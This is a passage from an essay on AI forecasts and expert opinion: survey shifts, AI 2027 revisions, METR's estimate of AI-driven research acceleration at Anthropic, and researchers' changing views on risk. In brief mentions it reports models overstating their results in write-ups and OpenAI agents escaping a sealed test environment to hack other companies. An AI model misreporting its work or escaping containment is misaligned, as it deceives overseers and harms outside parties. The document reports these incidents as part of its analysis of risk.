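| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines outdoing people at every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the second period. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, but respondents from the added ones gave similar answers, so the larger sample does not explain the shift. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2027.

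The dates for occupations are harder to understand. The 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every job almost seventy years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, even though jobs consist of tasks. The team had assigned the two questions to people at random, so the gap must come mainly from the questions rather than from differences between the groups who answered them.

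Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same study, suggested several reasons why answers to the two questions differed. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who received the question about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over last. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. Some of them may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although the question said to ignore that.

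A smaller change in wording also mattered. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines that could do every task, and the other half gave the probability for a fixed year. The first group's answers put such machines 17 years away, and the second group's put them 34 years away. Even 34 years was less than the 37 from the 2022 survey with both methods combined, so the shift towards earlier dates was real. Grace's team also used Hanson's method, asking respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come. The median projection from their answers was 19 years, close to the 24 years that people gave when asked directly about every task.

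Some forecasts stayed the same or moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a 2019 survey that again gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. Among the people who had also answered in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Grace and colleagues could compare forecasts for 18 narrower tasks with those from the 2016 survey, and the later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. Yet *Forecasting AI Progress* had found earlier dates for several near-term abilities in 2019, so expectations about particular tasks did not move steadily in one direction.

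In these surveys, only the question about occupations gives much support to the claim that experts thought human-level AI was centuries away. The surveys are also poor evidence for any exact date, because changing the wording of a question moved the answers by decades.

### Forecasts that came due

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI tests. These were the forecasters who guessed too low on MMLU. The table compares their average forecasts for June 2022 with the results, using rounded figures from Steinhardt's review *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

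| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics problems | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU exam questions | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73% | 75% |
| Recognising pictures altered to fool the program | 70% | 67% |

The forecasters' largest mistake was in mathematics, where the best score was about 7% when they began. They expected a gain of about six points, but models gained more than forty. They were too optimistic only about altered pictures, which test whether a program still works when someone is trying to deceive it. This kind of reliability matters for safety, and it did not necessarily improve as models became more capable.

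The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. "Superforecasters" (people with excellent records on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics) and specialists in global risks made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. One question was when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. According to the institute's 2025 review of the tournament's accuracy, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Participants also underestimated progress on other AI tests, but they overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so they were not cautious about every technology.

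By 2025 forecasters had begun to overestimate progress on some tests. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that a group of forecasters expected a best score of 88% by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real faults in software. The actual best score was 81%. The same group expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies actually earned. Customers evidently found the models more useful than one would expect from their test scores.

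Forecasts about research mathematics were much too late. In 2023 Grace's respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 22 years, and to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. It was found with AI, about 24 years earlier than the 2023 estimate. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needed insight.

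Proofs and some software suit current training methods unusually well because a program can check them. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by a forecaster at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how he had underestimated the models. He had expected them to manage software tasks about four times as long as those in standard tests if the results were cheap and easy to check, but the actual figure was around twenty times. On ordinary work inside AI companies, however, models could manage only tasks a half to a third as long as those in the standard tests. Someone who judges AI by its best results in mathematics and software will therefore overestimate how well it does other work.

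### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027, speeds up the company's research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as a fast scenario at about the 80th percentile, meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. Many readers, however, took the year in the title as the group's central forecast.

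AI 2027 included many numerical predictions so that it could be checked later. In February 2026 Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with events, dividing actual progress by predicted progress for each quantity. AI 2027 had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Across all the categories, progress was about 65% of the predicted pace.

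They then stretched the remaining schedule to match. The story begins in April 2025 and reaches full automation of coding about 1.75 years later. At 65% of the speed, that takes 1.75/0.65, or about 2.7 years, which gives late 2027. The same calculation moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put the two events at mid-2028 and mid-2030. The 65% figure depended on which predictions they included and how they weighted them. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, and preliminary data in July 2026 also pointed to about 75%.

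The group's actual forecasts were for a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. This milestone is narrower than human-level AI. The table gives two authors' median dates for it.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
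| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Over the year before January, both men had moved to later dates for when AI would take over programming. In April they moved back towards earlier dates, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why. The main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR records how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In January METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and time horizons measured on the new version grew faster. Kokotajlo now thought that the time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

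He also shortened the tasks that he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from those that take a person three years to those that take one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Dividing the task length by three removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Nobody has measured the right task length, so a good part of such a forecast depends on judgement.

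In August the group tried another method, explained by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They started with "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If AI doubles a programmer's speed, the uplift is 2 and the gain over working without AI is 1. Kokotajlo assumed that the gain doubled every five months and that the Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20, or a gain of 19. The wait was then

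log₂(19/1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

The date depends more on how quickly the gain doubles than on the starting uplift. An earlier METR study had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by only a year, but if the gain doubles every ten months instead of every five, the date moves to early 2030.

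The evidence for the doubling time came largely from Anthropic's surveys of its own employees, whose estimates of their uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that such a survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people struggle to judge their own speed-up accurately. Kokotajlo acknowledged that employees probably exaggerated, but argued that the trend would still be steep unless they exaggerated more in each survey.

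### An index of ability

Forecasters also needed a measure that covered more than programming. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of 37 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI, into a single score for each model. The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a number *a* for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

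1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A program finds the values that best fit all the known results. When a model's ability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D*, the expected score is 50%. When *a*(*C* − *D*) is 4, the expected score is 98.2%, and raising it to 5 adds only about one point. A benchmark that models have nearly mastered is therefore a poor measure of how much better the next model is, so researchers have to keep adding harder tests.

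In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, five points above the previous best, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it later that month. The index is scaled so that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. No score on the index corresponds to human performance, so it measures how quickly models are improving but not how far they are from human level.

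To test whether AI progress has sped up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well a straight line and several curves predicted results they had not been fitted to, using four measures of ability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to the arrival of reasoning models. This kind of acceleration could come from a single useful idea, without AI improving AI as I. J. Good had imagined.

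### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

METR tried to find out whether AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic invited the group to examine internal records, and between 12 August and 29 October 2026 METR's staff studied benchmark scores, computing use and employee numbers and interviewed about fifteen people. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models. But METR learned their scores and when most employees had begun using them, so it could measure progress that the public had not seen.

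METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed. METR said it would not be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The public part of the evidence uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. These assumptions matter because points on the index are not units of a fixed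 size. If the scale is slightly stretched at the top, steady progress will look like acceleration.

METR's figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was. But the newest unreleased models stayed on the faster trend, which makes a single lucky jump less likely.

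METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part a year earlier. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

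If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times as fast. Using the all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 1.9 gives about 1.3. The extremes that METR said would not surprise it give 1.2 and 2.6. The claim that AI was already contributing to its own improvement is therefore better supported than any particular estimate of how much it contributed.

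Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR controlled its own conclusions and described the kinds of evidence it could not publish, but readers have to trust its judgement of that evidence. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

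Anthropic's position was close to METR's. In a public report in August, it had said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. Anthropic's safety policy used a factor of two as a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

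### From a faster pace to an earlier date

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling progress may require much more than doubling the speed of research. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Suppose more computing power and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units while computing power still contributes one, algorithms would have to contribute three, so they would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

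Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI does not give them more of it. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, and the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling the speed with the same computers therefore takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic employees had said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. Cotra found this surprisingly close to her estimate, although METR had treated the polls as very loose evidence. By the same reasoning, the all-developer figure of 1.4 would require much less extra labour.

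The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week. Its new milestone was the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given the group's earliest forecast, a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it likely to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a higher standard than human-level AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

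They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
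| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods extend a recent trend without allowing for AI to speed it up further. The full model does allow for this, which is one reason it gives the earliest date. Adding a requirement that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May moved that date later.

The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks, because they rely heavily on information from one company. In August, the group had also been reassured by three methods that gave similar dates. Less than three months later, METR's report implied a speed-up that even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance. The group concluded that their model had been wrong, but someone who trusted it more could reasonably conclude that METR's estimate was probably somewhat too high,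 since METR itself allowed for a much lower figure. The group published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

Others reacted similarly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in his commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report had moved many people towards earlier dates. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, called the central finding significant despite its limits, and noted that METR had found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

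Even so, faster progress is not yet the explosion Good described. Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction depended on whether each improvement led to at least one more of the same size. METR measured how fast progress was going, not how many further improvements each improvement led to. AI could make research twice as fast and then run into a shortage of computing power or good ideas.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

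In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do the inventive part of AI research. It asked them to develop a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither model had seen the human method, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the human method.

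This is compatible with METR's finding, because a model that programs experiments quickly can help people test many more of their own ideas without having good ideas itself. METR, too, found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". But the AI Futures Project's milestone requires AI to replace the people who choose what to try. If AI's ability to make those choices improves more slowly than its programming, extending the recent trend will give too early a date. However, Epoch AI tested only one problem, and METR's evidence covered unreleased models.

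Companies' figures on their own productivity are a weak guide to this ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code does not necessarily mean better models, and the company acknowledged that AI could not yet design and build its own successor. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. METR's later report is evidence against his view that the gains were too small for a large acceleration, at least for one company.

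Some forecasters expected the remaining work to take decades. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had corrected DeepMind's scaling formula, gave an interview in April 2025 that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AGI Is Still 30 Years Away*. They doubted that AI could greatly speed up its own development without a large expansion in computing power and the rest of the economy. The interview came before the mathematical results of 2026 and METR's report, but neither disproves their argument, which is about how much work remains outside the tasks that AI already does well.

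Some forecasters at the AI Futures Project also allowed for a long wait. In August 2026 Lifland gave a 10% chance that even the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070 or never. Brendan Halstead's date for the same probability was January 2050. Lifland said he had moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo, using much of the same evidence, gave a 10% chance of arrival after April 2030. The three agreed much more closely on the earliest plausible date, which each put in the first half of 2027.

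People may also choose to slow AI development. While METR was working in Anthropic's offices, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). The AI Futures Project wanted companies to pause and governments to reach an international agreement. If these calls for a slowdown succeed, the project's forecast date for the Superhuman AI Researcher will prove too early, even if its view of the technology was correct.

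## Whether the experts' lack of worry was evidence

In 2008 few outsiders could judge whether advanced AI was near or dangerous, so many of them relied on the people who built AI, who seemed calm. The AAAI panel cited their comfort to reassure the public, and Andrew Ng later contrasted people who shipped AI products with worried outsiders. The reasoning was that the people who knew AI best would be worried if the danger were real, so it probably was not real because they were not worried.

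People reason this way about most technical subjects, and they are usually right to. Someone who knows no engineering can trust a bridge that engineers drive across, because engineers have inspected it and know from long experience which kinds of bridge fall down. The same reasoning works for AI only if researchers have examined the danger and their skill at building today's systems helps them foresee what much more capable ones will do.

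A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether they had examined it. Suppose that an outsider starts with a 20% chance that the danger is real. Suppose also that researchers who have studied the question have a 10% chance of being calm if the danger is real and a 90% chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, their calm lowers the chance of danger to

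(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74, or about 3%.

If the researchers have not studied the question, they have a 90% chance of being calm whether or not the risk is real, so the outsider's estimate should stay at 20%. An outsider who thinks there is a one in four chance that they have studied it should lower the estimate to about 16%.

### Karnofsky and the missing counterarguments

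Holden Karnofsky relied on the experts' lack of worry for years, and later explained in detail why he had stopped. His account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, begins in 2007, when he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and first heard about Yudkowsky's warning. He accepted much of it, because extremely powerful AI seemed possible in principle and he saw no particular reason to assume that its goals would match human values. But he felt unqualified to judge the Singularity Institute's work, and he gave the most weight to the fact that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it. Many people he spoke to found the ideas "wacky" or "silly", and he supposed there was a good reason for this.

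The institute's staff and supporters added to his doubts. Some of the staff seemed to think they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. Many of the supporters he met argued that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success justified a donation, although the institute rejected that argument.

In 2011 Karnofsky began to look harder for the objection he assumed the experts had. The best one he found was based on the difference between tools and agents. A tool, such as a route planner, calculates an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, while an agent acts on its own to achieve a goal. The institute assumed in its warnings that AI would be an agent, but none of the supporters he questioned could give him a good reason to expect agents. His friends in technical fields found it natural to think of AI as a tool. In his 2012 criticisms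 of the institute, he guessed that the experts' unstated objection was something like this.

He started to doubt that guess in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He learned that most of their colleagues took no interest in AI risk or avoided the subject for fear of seeming unserious. They didn't necessarily have a concrete reason for dismissing it. Yudkowsky had suspected such a taboo years earlier.

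Karnofsky thought Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made much the same case as the institute, only more clearly and carefully, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or criticize it harshly. Instead it won a great deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that aligning a machine's goals with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use the distinction between tools and agents. His friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. In early 2015, after a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, he decided that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist.

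Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. These risks involved both technical and social questions and did not fall naturally within any branch of computer science.

Nearly all of this evidence was about the experts rather than AI. New results played a smaller part. Excitement about reinforcement learning made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and deep learning made him doubt that people would be able to see how a system reached its decisions. He also came to expect transformative AI sooner, but only during 2015, after he had already accepted that the risk was real.

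His evidence had limits. Much of it came from friends, at a time when he was warming to the community that had first told him about AI risk. Researchers with good objections might not have bothered to answer a popular book. He said he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind. But he had made a specific prediction about how researchers would respond, and it had failed. If nobody is an expert on the danger, as he concluded, researchers' alarm would be no reason to accept it, just as their calm is no reason to dismiss it.

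### Selman and machine perception

The AAAI panel is a counterexample to Karnofsky's account, because its members had discussed the question for months. In a talk in about 2015, its co-chair, Bart Selman, said many researchers had changed their minds since the panel, almost entirely because of technical progress.

The main one was that machine perception had started to work. For fifty years, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that needed another system to supply a description of their surroundings, and usually no system could. Even the Stanford car that won the 2005 desert race, in Selman's words, "drove around 'blind'". Once computers could recognise objects and speech, researchers could connect the older programs to the real world. Selman's example was a project in which robots learned from video to recognise what people were doing, anticipated what they would do next,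 and planned sequences of hundreds of actions to help them.

Selman also saw the success of deep learning as evidence for what he called Moravec's "hardware hypothesis". The central ideas were old and had only needed far more computing power and data. He added that researchers had not predicted this.

All of this concerns how near advanced AI was. Selman reported that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching but had "no consensus on what should be done about this". He did not argue that a machine that could see would be harder to control. The panel's report had given almost no reason for its lack of worry except the field's slow pace. If that was the real reason, researchers should have become more worried when progress sped up, and many did.

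He still thought important problems remained, including common sense. He borrowed an example from Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A person knows at once that "it" means the table. Language models now routinely get such questions right.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind attracted far more attention, because he had done as much as anyone to make neural networks work. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes him as saying he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away." Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes him as saying, "I have suddenly switched my views," and gives his new,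 tentative estimate as 5 to 20 years.

Hinton had thought large language models handled language less well than people do, but he reconsidered when companies trained them on much more data. He still thought the brain was better in some ways, but in an interview printed in The San Juan Daily Star he said he suspected that what happens inside these systems "is actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

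That is a reason to think advanced AI is near. He had a different reason for thinking it dangerous, one he could have given in 1990. The Decoder reported that he knew of hardly any cases in which something less intelligent controlled something more intelligent. The argument is suggestive but incomplete. A chess program can beat anyone alive, but it still stops when its owner closes it. Greater intelligence threatens control only if the machine has goals of its own that conflict with its owner's, which is the issue Karnofsky raised with his question about tools and agents.

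Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. According to TIME, he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how soon AI might surpass people. In April 2023 he explained why he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* quotes him as citing an "unexpected acceleration" and saying he probably would not have signed a year earlier.

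Bengio had worried for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data, but that August he wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had not paid enough attention to the possibility of losing control of AI. For most of his career he had not thought about harmful uses of his research either, because the results seemed "so far from human capabilities". He now called this "wrong and short-sighted".

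This is direct evidence about why experts had been calm. One of the most accomplished researchers in the field had hardly considered the argument about control, because he thought advanced AI was distant. His silence in 2008 therefore did not mean he had found a flaw in the argument. Anyone who took that silence as evidence against the danger was relying on his timeline, which he later abandoned.

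Hinton's and Bengio's alarm deserves as much scrutiny as their earlier calm. Hinton had been confident that advanced AI was a long way off and admitted that he was wrong, which is some reason to doubt his new dates as well. Knowledge of neural networks also doesn't seem to settle how dangerous they are. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the same prize for their work on neural networks, but they disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio's estimate as 20%, Hinton's as 10–20%, and LeCun's as below 0.01%, though the people on its list did not all mean the same thing by "catastrophe".

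### The statements of 2023 and 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no date or probability, so someone who saw a 1% chance of extinction within fifty years could sign it as readily as someone who saw a 50% chance within five. Still, given who signed it, an outsider could no longer say that the leading people in the field were unworried.

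In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies issued a second statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and saw "a real risk" that capabilities would then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the work. They did not ask for an immediate pause. The website listed 1,171 names at one point, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher count the day after the statement was published.

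The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had tested AI capabilities for three years, said that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the moment when AI can build better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Yudkowsky had done twenty years earlier.

Ng had once cited the views of people who ship AI products, and many of those people had now signed a letter asking for help to slow down. But employees who choose to sign a letter are not a random sample of their companies, and they have their own interests. A warning that a company's product will soon automate research is also a kind of advertisement for it. A slower pace could cost the signatories money, though, which makes it harder to dismiss the letter as marketing.

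The letter also followed events that bear on whether people can control AI, not only on how fast it is improving. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some of its AI agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies. Higher test scores show that AI is becoming more capable, but not whether people can control it. The escape is evidence about control, though the failure was much smaller than the ones Yudkowsky described.

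### Researchers who remain unpersuaded

LeCun has disputed both that human-level AI is near and that it will be dangerous. He has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they learn too little about the physical world from text. In late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that works on "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build safe objectives into a machine. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) labels the scenario that matches his estimate "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI".

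The results of 2026 are only partial evidence against the first argument. Language models have proved famous conjectures, but mathematics consists of text that a program can check, and LeCun's doubts were mainly about the physical world. Many researchers shared his doubts about current methods. In a poll of 475 members of AAAI, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who agreed could still expect a new method to produce AGI soon, and the reasoning models had already shown how much a new training method could add.

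LeCun's second argument overlaps with the position of Yudkowsky, who also denied that a machine's goals follow from its intelligence. The two men disagree about whether engineers can reliably give a powerful machine the goals they intend. LeCun may be right that engineers can, but an estimate below 0.01% requires near-certainty that every developer will succeed, including careless ones.

Ng has also kept his view. In early 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, *The Batch*, that he preferred the phrase "responsible AI" to "AI safety", because safety depends on how people apply a technology. This argument is convincing for a tool but less so for an agent that takes many steps without supervision, since its owner chooses the task but not every action. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents, for example, are hard to describe as an application that somebody chose.

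In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly that AI would transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet had. They distinguished between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so even rapid invention need not cause rapid upheaval. They expected people to keep control by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They were more worried about accidents, misuse and inequality than about a machine that escapes human control.

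Faster progress does little to refute this, because Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for fast progress in methods. A better test is how quickly people hand work over to AI, and whether the familiar controls keep working. Hospitals and banks may well move slowly, but the companies that build AI adopt it much faster than their customers do. According to Axios, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. If AI's effect on AI research is the main danger, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection.

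Other critics accept that AI is doing serious harm but object to the emphasis on extinction. After Hinton resigned, Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, complained that he was neglecting harms such as fake pornographic images of women. "He’s skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off," she told Fortune (2023). Someone could accept this argument about priorities and still believe that Hinton's fear was justified.

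### What researchers say when asked about risk

Surveys are a better guide to what ordinary researchers think than the views of famous ones. Katja Grace's team, whose surveys found a sharp shift in forecasts in 2023, also asked respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to give probabilities for how good or bad the long-run result would be. The table shows these answers alongside the forecast dates.

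| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date with a 50% chance of such machines | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected advanced AI moved thirteen years closer. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. ChatGPT led them to expect advanced AI sooner, but not to think it more dangerous. This was reasonable, because they were answering on the assumption that the machines would exist, so an earlier arrival mattered only if it left too little time to prepare.

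The 5% figure from 2016 also weakens the claim that experts were unworried before language models succeeded. In 2012 and 2013, respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey had already put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Nobody has comparable figures for 2008, but once pollsters asked for probabilities, researchers who said little about the danger in public gave answers that most people would find alarming.

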